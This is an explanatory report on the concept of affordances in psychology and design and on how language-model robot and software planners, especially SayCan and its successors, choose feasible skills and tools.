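# Affordances in robotics and software: can language-model planners choose tools reliably?

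## What an affordance is, and what a language-model planner does

An affordance is a possibility for action that an object or setting offers a particular agent. A mug is graspable for a hand that can close round it, and a doorway is passable for a body narrower than the gap. The idea comes from the psychology of perception. Designers adopted it in the 1980s, and roboticists now use it to limit a language model's proposals to what a given robot can do. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue the text it is given. It can turn a request such as "clean up the spill" into a list of plausible steps, but those steps may not suit the robot that must carry them out or the objects within its reach. The same problem arises in software, when a model has to choose one function from the dozens or hundreds available.

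### Gibson's idea

The American psychologist James J. Gibson first used the noun "affordance" in print in 1966. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, explain that he meant it to replace the philosophers' word "value" and that he refined it through the 1970s. His fullest account is chapter 8 of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. The chapter, titled "The Theory of Affordances" like an essay he published in 1977, defines affordances as the things an environment makes available to an animal, whether they help or harm it.

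His first example is the ground. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. What counts as large enough depends on the animal's size, and what counts as rigid enough depends on its weight. The surface of a pond, for example, supports a water bug but not a cow. A supporting surface at knee height also affords sitting, though knee height is different for a child and an adult. Grasping depends on the body too. An object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can pick up a five-inch cube with one hand but not a ten-inch cube, unless it has a handle.

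An affordance in this sense stays the same when a person's needs change. Gibson held that a postbox affords posting to any letter-writer in a community with a postal service, even on days when she has nothing to send; the affordance is "always there to be perceived". He was disagreeing with the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who had held that a postbox "invites" posting only while a person has a letter to post. An affordance can also go unnoticed. In the visual cliff experiments, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk laid a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop. The glass would have held a crawling infant, yet many infants patted it and refused to crawl onto it. Adults make the opposite mistake when they walk into a closed glass door. Affordances also include harms, so a knife affords both cutting and being cut, depending on how a person handles it.

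### A measured case: Warren's stairs

If an affordance is relative to a body, a ruler alone cannot measure it. William Warren's answer was to use the body as the ruler. Warren, in *Perceiving affordances* (1984), reported three experiments on stair climbing in which he varied the height of the riser, the vertical face of a step, in relation to the length of the climber's leg. He sorted people into a short group and a tall group, showed them steps of different heights and asked which ones they could climb. The tall group accepted higher steps, as anyone would expect. For each group Warren then found the critical step, which Lobo and colleagues describe as the height that people judged climbable on half of the occasions and unclimbable on the other half. When he divided that height by leg length, the difference between the groups disappeared. For short and tall people alike the boundary lay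 at 0.88:

critical riser height ÷ leg length = 0.88

Someone with an 80-centimetre leg should therefore accept steps up to about 70 centimetres high as climbable, and someone with a 95-centimetre leg should accept steps up to about 84. Only the second person could climb a 75-centimetre ledge, so you can't tell whether a ledge is climbable by measuring the ledge alone.

Warren also had a mechanical explanation for where the boundary falls. In his model, the critical height is the length of the whole leg, plus the upper leg, minus the lower leg. When a climber stands on one straight leg and lifts the other thigh as far as it will go, the hip is a leg's length above the floor, the knee is a thigh's length above the hip, and the foot hangs a shin's length below the knee. A step higher than that foot is out of reach. If the thigh and shin together make up the leg, the critical height is twice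 the length of the thigh, and a ratio of 0.88 corresponds to a thigh that is 44 per cent of the leg. One ratio can work for adults of very different heights because their legs have much the same proportions. A comfortable riser is lower, at about a quarter of leg length, based on both energy use and people's visual preferences, as Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) recount in *The affordance of barrier crossing in young children exhibits dynamic, not geometric, similarity*.

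The figure of 0.88 depends on taking the 50% point as the boundary, which is a convention. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that definitions of the critical point vary greatly between studies, some of which use the most extreme height or gap at which the action still succeeds. Close to the boundary, it makes more sense to give a chance of success than a plain yes or no.

Other features of the body matter besides leg length. Snapp-Childs and Bingham review studies of older adults with weaker legs and stiffer hips, whose limit was lower than their leg length predicts. In their own experiment, 11 four-year-olds, 11 six-year-olds and 10 adults stepped over or onto barriers scaled to their leg length. The four-year-olds lifted their toes higher than the adults, relative to leg length, and their steps varied more from trial to trial. Across the three kinds of barrier, people left a margin of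 roughly twice their variability, plus a constant. What a barrier affords thus depends partly on how reliably the walker moves. Likewise, a robot arm that can reach a cup but places its gripper a few centimetres off on every third attempt does not have the same affordances as a steadier arm of the same length.

The method also works for doorways, where it distinguishes what is possible from what people believe is possible. *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) looks back on experiments in which large and small adults began to turn their shoulders when a gap was narrower than 1.3 times their shoulder width. When only asked to judge whether they could walk straight through, they put the limit at 1.16 times. The experimenters then secretly raised the floor behind a viewing screen, which altered the apparent height of the observer's eyes above the ground and made narrower gaps look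 passable. This changed the perceived affordance, meaning what a person believes she can do with a thing, but not the affordance itself, because the gaps and the observers' shoulders were the same.

### Where does an affordance reside?

Everyone in Gibson's tradition accepts that climbability involves both a step and a leg, but they disagree about what kind of thing climbability is. Gibson's 1979 chapter does not settle the question, since he wrote that an affordance is neither an objective nor a subjective property, "or it is both if you like". The blog essay *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026) notes that psychologists still argue about this a good deal.

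Michael Turvey treats affordances as dispositions of the environment, comparable to the solubility of sugar, which belongs to the sugar but shows itself only in water. The animal has a matching capacity, which Turvey calls an effectivity, and the action occurs when the two meet in the right circumstances. Anthony Chemero objects that a disposition always shows itself when the conditions are right, whereas a person can trip on a climbable stair. He prefers to treat an affordance as a relation between animal and environment, much as "taller than" is a relation between two people and not a property of either one. Lobo and colleagues object that Chemero's relations are normative, which allows an action to go right or wrong, and that this fits badly with Gibson's claim that perception is direct. On Gibson's view, patterns in the light specify affordances by natural law, so the perceiver does not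 need to infer them.

Many roboticists instead treat affordances as knowledge inside the agent. They train a vision system on labelled images until it attaches "cutting" to a blade, and the robot uses the label. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) ask what determines the content of such a representation and what keeps it accurate as the world changes. A blade that has gone blunt would still be labelled "cutting". In *Gibsonian Affordances for Roboticists* (2007), Chemero and Turvey had already argued that treating affordances as internal representations puts a barrier between the animal and its environment and is incompatible with direct perception. They also argued that roboticists can use the concept without changing it in this way.

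This disagreement affects how robots are built. If affordances belong to the environment, a builder can write one detector for handles and flat surfaces, use it on many robots, and describe each robot's abilities separately. If affordances are relations, the builder must work them out for each pairing of robot and object, and again whenever either one changes. For example, a robot that picks up a wide tray may no longer fit through the door it has just used. Sometimes an affordance changes in a second or two. *Affordance as general value function* (2020) discusses a driverless car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, where a gap that affords a safe turn becomes one that affords a collision, with no clear line between the two.

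Stored knowledge is the easiest option, because a builder can write it down once as a table that any program can read. But the table may be wrong about a particular robot or room, and the builder has to sort things into classes, which Gibson thought unnecessary. A person can see that a stone could serve as a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer without deciding what to call it. AutoGPT+P, a robot planner that later sections examine in detail, departs from Gibson by looking up an object's possible uses by its class. Some compromise of this kind is hard to avoid with a language model, which works from text, or from text and images, and has no body of its own to compare with the height of a stair.

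### Planners, grounding and three kinds of tool

A language-model planner is a system in which a large language model chooses, or helps to choose, the steps towards a goal. A person states the goal in ordinary words. The system gives the model this request, usually with a description of the surroundings and the available actions, and other software turns the model's text into action. In some systems the model writes the whole plan at the start. In others it proposes one step, receives a report of what happened and proposes the next. In a third arrangement, the model only translates the request into a formal notation, commonly the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a classical planner searches for a sequence of actions. A classical planner is a conventional program that works from a formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal.

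Robots usually carry out a language model's plan through skills, which are behaviours engineers have built in advance, such as "pick up the object" or "open the drawer". The planner has to call these skills in a workable order. Each skill has preconditions, which must be true before it can succeed. For example, the gripper must be empty before the robot can pick anything up.

Grounding means tying the model's words to the objects, states and abilities actually present. Suppose a model answers a request to clean up a spill with "wipe the table with the sponge". The kitchen may have no sponge, the sponge may be on a shelf above the robot's reach, or it may be within reach while the gripper is already holding a plate. The instruction sounds equally plausible in each case because the model learned from text about what people commonly do with sponges, and people have two hands and can stretch.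 Warren's stairs pose the same problem. A model may well have learned that stairs are for climbing, but it cannot infer a particular robot's leg length from that fact.

The word "tool" has several meanings in this field. A physical tool is an object that an agent uses to act on another object, such as a screwdriver or, in one of Gibson's examples, the stick a caged chimpanzee uses to rake in a banana. A software tool is a function that a model can call, for instance to search a database or send a message. AutoGPT+P also uses "tool" for the four internal procedures its model chooses among, named Plan, Partial Plan, Explore and Suggest Alternative. This report uses "internal tool" only for those four.

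A model receives a software tool only as text: a name, a description and a list of parameters. A room-booking function might have the name "reserve_room", the description "Books a meeting room for a given time", and parameters for the room, starting time and duration, each marked as required or optional. The application gives the model this text along with the user's request. If the model chooses the function, it writes the name and a value for each parameter, and the application runs the code and returns the result as more text. Much of this exchange now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and supplies their names, descriptions and parameters in a common format, so any application that supports the standard can pass them to its model.

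Ordinarily the model gets no sight of the code behind the description. Nor does the description usually reveal whether this user has permission to book rooms, or whether the server is working today. Software tools therefore have affordances in Gibson's sense, relative to whoever calls them and to the state of the system, and the model has to judge them from a label that somebody else wrote. A function whose description does not match its code is the software counterpart of the glass door. (The next section takes up Donald Norman, who turned "affordance" into a word about what users perceive, and later needed a separate word for the signs that guide them.)

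### Four ways to judge a choice of tool

"Reliable" can mean several things, and published tests do not all measure the same one. A robot might, for example, have to tighten a loose screw in a chair.

One way to evaluate a planner is to check whether it picked the right tool, usually by comparing its choice with an answer key. This is easy to score, but the score is only as good as the key. A coin will turn many slotted screws, so a key that lists only "screwdriver" marks a workable choice as an error. Gibson's stone would be hard to score for the same reason, because it has many uses. With software tools, the key often has to cover the parameters as well, since a call to the correct booking function with the wrong date is useless.

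A plan is valid if the preconditions of each step hold when the robot reaches that step and the goal is met after the last one. A robot may choose the right screwdriver and still have an invalid plan, for example if it plans to reach into the drawer before opening it. A program can check validity without moving the robot, but it checks the plan against a description of the world. If that description puts the screwdriver in the wrong drawer, a valid plan will fail.

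The task succeeds if the chair's screw is tight at the end, whatever the plan looked like. The success rate therefore depends on the quality of the hardware and skills as well as the quality of the choice, since a gripper can slip during a flawless plan and a poor plan can succeed through luck or a retry.

The remaining measure is economy, meaning whether the system avoided unnecessary steps. Testers can compare the length of a plan with the shortest one known, or count extra calls to software, each of which takes time and sometimes costs money. A robot can choose the right tool, follow a valid plan and tighten the screw, yet spend most of its effort opening and shutting four drawers before taking the screwdriver from the first.

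## Norman's doors and screens

Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, brought Gibson's word into design in his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*. The idea for the book came from a year he spent in Cambridge, England, in a building where some doors opened with a push, some with a pull and at least one by sliding, and nothing showed which was which. Norman (2002) tells the story in a preface to *The Design of Everyday Things*, the book's later title. He wanted to know how people manage with tens of thousands of objects, many of which they will encounter only once.

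### How a handle misleads

The best-known example is a door with a vertical bar for a handle that opens only with a push. A visitor sees a bar thin enough to grip and takes hold of it. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) explains that a hand gripping a vertical bar is well placed to pull, while a hand against a flat plate is better placed to push. So she pulls, and the door stays shut. She can't tell from this whether it is locked, so she may try pushing, or she may give up and leave. A flat plate in place of the bar would have led her to push without instructions. People now call such doors "Norman doors", and Norman's rule of thumb is that a thing is badly designed if someone has had to paste instructions on it.

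A door can also fail by giving no guidance. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, the first chapter of the revised book, Norman (2013) describes a friend who got trapped between two rows of glass doors at a European post office. To make the doors look better, the designer had left no hinges or supporting pillars visible. The friend came through the first row, turned away for a moment, drifted to the right and pushed the next door on its hinged side. It didn't move, so he assumed it was locked. He tried the door beside it, then tried to go back out, but neither worked. He escaped only when he saw other people pass through further along and followed them.

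### From what is possible to what a user perceives

For Gibson, an affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it, so the post office doors always afforded opening. In his 1988 book, Norman instead defined affordances as "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", chiefly those that determine how someone could use it (quoted in McGrenere and Ho, 2000, *Affordances*). In an endnote, he added that affordances result from mental interpretation, based on past knowledge and experience, and acknowledged that many of Gibson's followers held a conflicting view. McGrenere and Ho compare the two uses with a door that has neither handle nor plate. Under Gibson's definition, the door affords opening to anyone able to open it, but under Norman's 1988 usage it does so only once something shows which way it opens and the person has learned to read that sign.

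An old argument between Norman and Gibson over direct perception lay behind this. Norman rejected the idea because he thought the brain must first interpret what reaches the senses. According to Norman, Gibson sometimes ended the discussion by switching off his hearing aids.

Designers adopted the word enthusiastically and used it loosely. In 1999, an interface designer wrote in an email discussion of having put an affordance on a screen, and Norman sent an exasperated reply. In the published version, *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (Norman, 1999), he took part of the blame. He said he had meant perceived affordances, "which are not at all the same as real ones", and promised to replace "affordance" with "perceived affordance" throughout the book when he revised it.

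### Does an icon afford clicking?

Norman's main example in 1999 was the icon. A mouse lets the user click anywhere on the screen, and drawing an icon does not change that affordance. The icon shows where a click will do something useful, but only to people who have learned the convention. Similarly, when the cursor changes from an arrow to a hand over a link, the user can still click anywhere. To change the affordance, the designer would have to lock the mouse button whenever the cursor was in the wrong place, a solution Norman called "somewhat ponderous".

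Norman described three kinds of constraint that guide a user. A physical constraint makes an action impossible, as when the cursor cannot leave the screen. A logical constraint relies on reasoning, as when someone who has to click on five places and can see only four works out that the fifth is out of view. A cultural constraint is a convention, such as the scroll bar. In his shorter essay *Affordances and Design*, Norman recalls early programs in which moving the bar down also moved the text down, the reverse of what later became standard. People can ignore a logical or cultural constraint but not a physical one. Similarly, the builder of a language-model planner can have the robot's software block any skill whose preconditions do not hold, or merely instruct the model in writing not to choose it.

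McGrenere and Ho object that Norman's argument covers only the hardware. They count the functions a user can run as affordances too, so a word processor affords editing and a scroll bar affords scrolling, even if people recognise a scroll bar only by convention. This seems right, because when a programmer attaches a print command to an icon, a click on that spot does something it did not do before. Norman's point still holds for an icon with no command attached, since drawing it does not let the user do anything new.

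### Signifiers

Norman changed his mind again in his later essay *Design as Communication*, where he accepted that "I put an affordance here" makes sense as a description of a message from designer to user. The essay also discusses menu items that turn grey when they do not apply. The grey text shows that a command exists but is unavailable, and the user has to guess why and what would make it available.

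Norman (2008) later told designers, in *Signifiers, not affordances*, to forget affordances and provide signifiers instead. A signifier is any perceivable cue, deliberate or accidental. For someone running to catch a train, an empty platform is a signifier that the train has gone. Norman noted that this cue is less dependable in a busy city station, where many trains use the same platform.

In the 2013 edition, Norman kept both words. He defines an affordance as a relationship between an object's properties and an agent's abilities, which is close to Gibson's definition, and a signifier as a sign that shows what to do and where. For the visitor at the push door, the affordance is that she can open it by pushing, the signifier is the bar, and the perceived affordance is her belief that a pull will work. Norman blurs the last two when he writes that some signifiers, such as door handles, simply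 are perceived affordances. It helps to keep them separate because two people can see the same bar and form different beliefs, as when a colleague who uses the door every day knows to push.

### Gaver's table

In 1991, William Gaver, a Xerox researcher in Cambridge, had already distinguished the possibility of an action from the information about it. His table classifies cases by whether the action is possible and whether the available information suggests that it is.

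| Gaver's term | Possible? | Suggested? | Everyday example | Software example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible affordance | Yes | Yes | A flat plate on a door that opens with a push | A raised-looking button that runs a command |
| Hidden affordance | Yes | No | A door concealed in a panelled wall | The typed command "ls -la", which lists files but appears nowhere on the screen |
| False affordance | No | Yes | A pull handle on a locked door | Underlined text that is not a link |
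| Correct rejection | No | No | A solid wall that nobody tries to walk through | Plain text that nobody clicks to open another page |

The table sorts actions, so one object can appear in two rows. With the misleading push door, pulling it open is a false affordance and pushing it open is a hidden one. A hidden affordance can also be dangerous, as in Gaver's example of a brushwood-covered pit, which affords falling.

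Some cases fit the table badly. Norman once saw a row of vertical pipes that seemed to block a service road in a park, then watched a park vehicle drive through them. The pipes were rubber, so driving through was possible, and "hidden affordance" is the nearest term. But Gaver defines a hidden affordance as one for which there is no information, and here drivers had good reason to believe the road was closed. McGrenere and Ho object to the name "false affordance" because the information is false and there is no affordance.

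Gaver also described sequential affordances, where one action reveals the next. A lever handle on a door looks graspable, but a person may have to press down on it to discover that it turns. Pulling it then shows whether the door will open. A planner can learn about a room in the same way if it plans one step at a time, but not if it writes its whole plan at the start.

### One word, several meanings

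In 2000, McGrenere and Ho reviewed 19 papers, mostly from the main annual conference on human–computer interaction, to see how researchers were using the word "affordance." Eight followed Gibson and used it to mean a possible action, six followed Norman's 1988 book and used it to mean a perceived suggestion, and five did neither, including one that applied it to an on-screen joystick. The sample, which came from a keyword search, is too small to show how common each meaning was, but it shows that readers could not assume a shared one. Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) found that interpretations were still multiplying and judged many of them incompatible with Gibson's.

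McGrenere and Ho thought the confusion did practical harm. A designer has to make a program useful, by giving it the right functions, and usable, by letting people find and understand them. If "affordance" covers both jobs, a team can keep improving labels and icons without noticing that the program lacks a function its users need. They recommended going back to Gibson's meaning but replacing its plain yes or no with two scales, one for how easy an action is and one for how clear the information about it is. For example, a user who shortens the printing command "lpr -Pmyprinter" to "lpm" makes printing easier, but a newcomer looking at the screen is no more likely to discover the command.

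Designers can use Norman's distinction between affordance and signifier to decide what to repair. The man in the post office needed a visible pillar, and a lighter door would not have helped him. It is less clear who must be able to read a signifier. In the 2013 edition, the agent in an affordance may be an animal, a machine or a robot, but Norman defines a signifier as something that communicates "appropriate behavior to a person".

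### Interfaces for software agents

That gap matters when a language model operates software designed for human eyes. Many such agents read the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a web page's code, or a list drawn from that tree, rather than seeing the screen as a person does. A designer can make a grey rectangle look like a button while the code marks it only as a rectangle, which leaves the agent without the signifier that a person sees.

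The idea of signifiers for software agents is older than the current planners. *Signifiers as a First-class Abstraction in Hypermedia Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) applied Norman's term to programs that navigate by following links, and combined it with Chemero's relational view of affordances. In *Affordance Representation and Recognition for Autonomous Agents* (2025), Habtom Gidey, Niklas Huber, Alexander Lenz and Alois Knoll take up a similar problem for agents built on language models and propose two design patterns, or reusable solutions to a recurring engineering problem.

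The first pattern shortens a web page before the model reads it. Scripts, styling and trackers often make up 80 to 90% of the text in a page's raw code, according to studies that Gidey and colleagues cite. A separate component removes these, along with anything irrelevant to the task, and gives the agent a short list of what it can do on the page. Gidey and colleagues warn that careless pruning can remove an element the agent needs. In Gaver's terms, this would turn a perceptible affordance into a hidden one.

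Their second pattern is for services the agent has not encountered before. Each service publishes a description in a standard format, listing the values an agent can read or set, the actions it can call, the events it can subscribe to, and the technical protocol for each. Gidey and colleagues illustrate the two patterns with a hotel booking. The agent reads the simplified booking page, follows a link called "Smart Room Controls", receives a description of the room's thermostat, and can then offer to set the temperature before the guest arrives. They present this as preliminary work and report no experiment, so they have not shown how often a model would choose the right action. The standard calls the entries in such a description "interaction affordances". By Norman's later definitions they are closer to signifiers, and Gidey and colleagues acknowledge that a badly written one can mislead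 the agent.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, go further and argue that developers should build software from small functions that an agent can call directly, and keep screens mainly for supervision and handling exceptions. Each function would have an explicit contract covering its inputs, outputs, side effects and ways of failing. They argue that people can often guess such details from context, but agents fail when the details are missing. The descriptions must also be short, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. They do not test this argument either.

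In *Affora*, Jin Gao (2026), an independent researcher, presents and tests a set of rules and ready-made components for web pages that both people and agents use. The agents were small and mid-tier models, chiefly two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 called Luna and Terra, at a low reasoning setting. In the first study, they operated sixty kinds of component, such as date pickers and drop-down lists. A mid-tier model succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML, the basic language of web pages, and between 68% and 87% of the time with eight popular component libraries on the same tasks. In a separate series of repairs, correcting how the code labelled each control raised success from 43% to 67%, and also exposing the available choices and current state raised it to 90%. Appearance mattered far less, and agents that read the page's structure completed 99.5% of tasks across sixteen visual themes.

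The results on complete sites were mixed. On test sites Gao had built, success rose from 46 of 60 attempts to all 60, but a plain file of written instructions did equally well. On an administration program by other developers, the redesign helped where a menu's label did not indicate what was behind it, raising success from 16 of 71 attempts to 46 of 72. Where the label was a good guide, success fell slightly, from 70 of 89 to 66 of 89. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the published rules made no difference, with 9 successes in 117 attempts before and after. The shop's code hid its option buttons in a way the rules did not cover. When Gao added a rule for that case, successes rose to 80.

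Gao also tested whether seven established principles of interface design hold for agents. Telling the agent how to recover from an error helped. Splitting a form into several steps and asking for confirmation both added work with no demonstrated gain in completion, though the study did not measure whether confirmation prevents harmful mistakes. The agents did not consistently benefit from being told why a control was disabled, the explanation Norman had found missing from greyed-out menus.

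## SayCan: weighing what is useful against what is possible

A label such as "pick up the sponge" describes what a skill is for, but not whether a robot can do it at that moment. In April 2022, a team from Google and Everyday Robots, which supplied the robot, introduced a way to measure whether it can. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes their system, SayCan, the first well-known planner to combine a language model with a measure of affordance. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls it "an early milestone". The team obtained its results with PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and roboticists have since moved on from the method in most respects.

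### Two numbers for every skill

The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short label. Ahn and colleagues had a language model score these labels instead of writing its own steps, because a model that writes freely might propose something the robot can't do, such as going to the shop when asked for an apple. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a phrase gives the probability of the whole phrase. The program gave the model the request and any steps already taken, then read off the probability of every label.

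That probability stands for how useful the skill would be. A second function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is now. SayCan multiplies them:

P(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ P(success | s, ℓ) × P(ℓ | i)

Here i is the instruction, s is the current state of the robot and the room, and ℓ is the skill's label. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", which is enough to rank the skills. The formula assumes that a successful skill advances the task with probability P(ℓ | i) and that a failed one does not advance it. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, the program adds that skill's label to the text, and the scoring starts again. The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

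Suppose someone has spilled a drink and wants something to clean it up, but no sponge is in view. The numbers below are invented.

| Skill | Useful? | Possible now? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the coke can | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

"Pick up the sponge" sounds the most sensible, but it loses by nine to one because there is nothing to grasp. Once the robot has driven to the sponge, the affordance score for picking it up might rise from 0.05 to 0.90, and that action would then win. The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) shows a real example in which the language model scored "pick up the sponge" highest, but the affordance scores changed the choice to "find a sponge".

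### Where the second number came from

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A value function estimates the total reward a robot can expect from its present state if it continues a given behaviour. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if a skill had succeeded by the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the expected total is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which is the probability of success. A value of 0.7 for "pick up the apple" therefore means that about seven in ten attempts from such a position should work. This is an affordance in nearly Gibson's sense, since it depends on the robot as well as the apple.

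In the working system, according to the appendix, only "pick up" used a learned value function. The team converted its raw output into a probability by treating values of 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. For "go to" they used distance, on a scale of up to 100 metres. If nearer places score higher on that scale, everything in a kitchen scores close to 1. They fixed "put down" at 1.0, reasoning that the language model already encoded the fact that putting down follows picking up. They fixed "done" at 0.1 so that the robot would stop when nothing else was feasible. They also lowered the score of any skill the robot had just completed, such as driving to a table it was already beside.

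For "pick up", the score also estimated one controller's chances of success while a different controller moved the arm. The value function behind the score came from reinforcement learning, largely in a simulator. The controller that moved the arm had learned by imitating people, and it succeeded more often. Operators had recorded 68,000 demonstrations for it over 11 months, steering ten robots with virtual-reality controllers.

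### The kitchen tests

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in seven families, first in a mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and then in a real office kitchen. The robot had one arm, a two-fingered gripper and wheels, and worked with 15 objects and five locations. Three people judged each plan and each performance, and two had to agree for it to count as a success. A plan could therefore pass without matching one fixed answer. The table gives results from the mock kitchen, and its final column shows the results when the robot chose actions using only the language model's score.

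| Family | Number | Example | Planned correctly | Carried out | Planned correctly without affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | Let go of the coke can | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Abstract nouns | 15 | Bring me a fruit | 67% | 47% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs | 15 | Restock the rice chips on the far counter | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Structured language | 15 | Move the rice chips to the far counter | 93% | 87% | 93% |
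| Embodiment | 11 | Put the coke on the counter, from various starting states | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | A request for a favourite drink | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Long-horizon | 15 | Throw away a spilled coke, then bring something to clean with | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | | 84% | 74% | 67% |

Affordances raised the share of correct plans from 67% to 84%, or from 68 instructions to 85. Five of those 17 extra plans came from the small embodiment family, where the right next step depends on whether the robot is already at the counter or holding the can. Results didn't change for structured requests, which spell out what to do. Overall, correct plans rose by a quarter and wrong plans fell by half, so the claim in the paper's introduction that grounding "nearly doubles" performance doesn't hold for correct plans. The 17-point gain reflects the whole affordance side, including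 hand-set rules, so it can't be credited to the learned value function alone. The team did not run the version without affordances on the robot, so nobody knows how many more tasks it finished because of them.

SayCan's advantage was smaller in a second comparison, against a system in which PaLM wrote its plan freely and a program matched each sentence to the nearest skill on the list. That system produced 74% correct plans, ten points below SayCan. With a version of PaLM that had about a ninth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, it got 72%. Making the language model much larger helped far less than telling the system what the robot could do. The choice of language model still mattered. When the team put an older Google model, FLAN, into the full system, it planned 70% of tasks correctly and carried out 61%. The project page reports these FLAN figures, so readers may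 come across two sets of results for SayCan.

In the real kitchen, the robot's skills failed more often, though it planned about as well as before. It planned 81% of the instructions correctly but carried out only 60%. Completion dropped most for structured requests, from 87% to 47%, while correct plans stayed at 93%.

The team attributed 65% of the planning errors in the mock kitchen to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. On long tasks the model often stopped too soon, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Having it write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped with such requests, but the team showed only a few successful examples and gave no success rate.

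### What the product leaves out

SayCan can choose only from its list of skills. The team had trained or planned 551 skills, but the main tests used only picking up, putting down and moving about, partly because skills such as opening drawers were too unreliable. To add a skill, an engineer has to supply a controller, a label, a way of estimating its chance of success and an example for the language model. The team added drawer skills this way and ran 21 trials. Every plan was correct, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks, often because it had not opened the drawer far enough to put anything in. Ahn and colleagues considered the range and quality of the skills the system's main bottleneck.

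A misspelling in a skill's label, or "a" in place of "an", could lower the probability of the right skill. The worked examples that the team placed before each request could do the same. If too many of them involved apples, the scores for apples became unreliable.

SayCan is also greedy: it takes the best-scoring next step without searching through what would follow. In one task, the robot had to fetch a bag of chips from a drawer and close the drawer with its only arm. It had to take the chips out, set them on the counter, close the drawer and pick them up again. A value function for "pick up the chips" does not account for the gripper soon being needed elsewhere, so the order has to come from what the language model has learned about such sequences. A classical planner, which AutoGPT+P uses, would search for the order instead.

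SayCan also doesn't check whether a skill worked. If the gripper misses a can, the program still adds "pick up the coke can" to the text, so the language model's likely next choices are to bring the can over and put it down. The affordance score for "put down" is always 1.0, so the robot may well deliver nothing. The camera offers a partial safeguard, because the system recalculates the affordance score for picking up the can at every step, and that score would still be high. But it is multiplied by the language model's score, which is based on text saying the robot has already picked up the can. *TrySee* (2026) classes SayCan as open-loop, meaning that the planner gets no feedback during execution. That is slightly too strong, because SayCan does get feedback, though only through the affordance scores.

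### Telling the model what happened

Three months later, Huang, Xia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SayCan, published a remedy in *Inner Monologue* (2022). After each skill, their system adds a report to the language model's prompt. The report can state whether the skill succeeded and which objects are in the scene. If a grasp fails, the prompt records the failure, so the model is likely to try again.

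They tested this on a robot in a real kitchen and deliberately made its skills fail in some trials. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks overall, but almost none in the trials with induced failures. Adding reports of success or failure raised the overall rate to 48.7%, and also adding reports of the objects present raised it to 60.4%. The 30.8% is not comparable with the 74% from the earlier test because the tasks and conditions were different. People supplied the object descriptions, so the 60.4% measures how well the planner worked with good information rather than what a robot could do alone. Even with that information, the model sometimes ignored a report and continued with its plan.

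### What replaced the score, and what remains

Later planners dropped SayCan's parts one at a time. Song and colleagues trace the sequence from Grounded Decoding, which loosened the fixed list of skills, through multimodal models that process images of the scene directly, to systems that write their plans as computer code. Other systems abandoned the list. *EgoActor* (2026) argues that ready-made skills suit humanoid robots poorly because their bodies can move in so many ways, and it has a model predict movements such as steps and head turns. This is part of a wider shift towards vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and an instruction straight into motion. Parada (2026) announced Google's latest such model in November, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The leaders of the team behind it include one of SayCan's authors.

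Later systems have kept SayCan's division of labour more than its formula. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a pair of models in which a planner gives a plain-language instruction for each step and a vision-language-action model carries it out. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) presents a successor that works the same way and can also call software tools. Some systems still use a list of skills. In *Compositional Humanoid Manipulation through Isomorphic Teleoperation and Independent Skill Routing* (2026), a multimodal model picks from predefined skills, but each skill now has a condition for deciding when it is complete. *CHASE* (2026) lets the planner request a new skill when the existing ones fall short.

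Planners now normally check whether a skill has worked. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, describe multimodal models that check a skill's preconditions before it starts and its effects afterwards, then suggest a way to recover if something has gone wrong. These systems get information about the scene from a camera, whereas Inner Monologue needed a person to describe it.

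Planners now rarely multiply a language score by a value function, but ranking candidates by a learned score has reappeared for single movements. In *RoVer* (2025), a vision-language-action model proposes a movement, the system generates small variations on it, and a separate model scores them all so that the robot can perform the best one. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) first predicts what the camera would see after each candidate and ranks those predictions by progress towards the goal. The benefit can be modest. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) ranked 16 candidates at a time and reports that the four with the highest learned values included a successful one 66.7% of the time, compared with 56.9% for four chosen at random. These scores also combine usefulness and feasibility into one number, whereas SayCan scored them separately, so its developers could tell whether an error came from a poor choice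 of action or a misjudged grasp.

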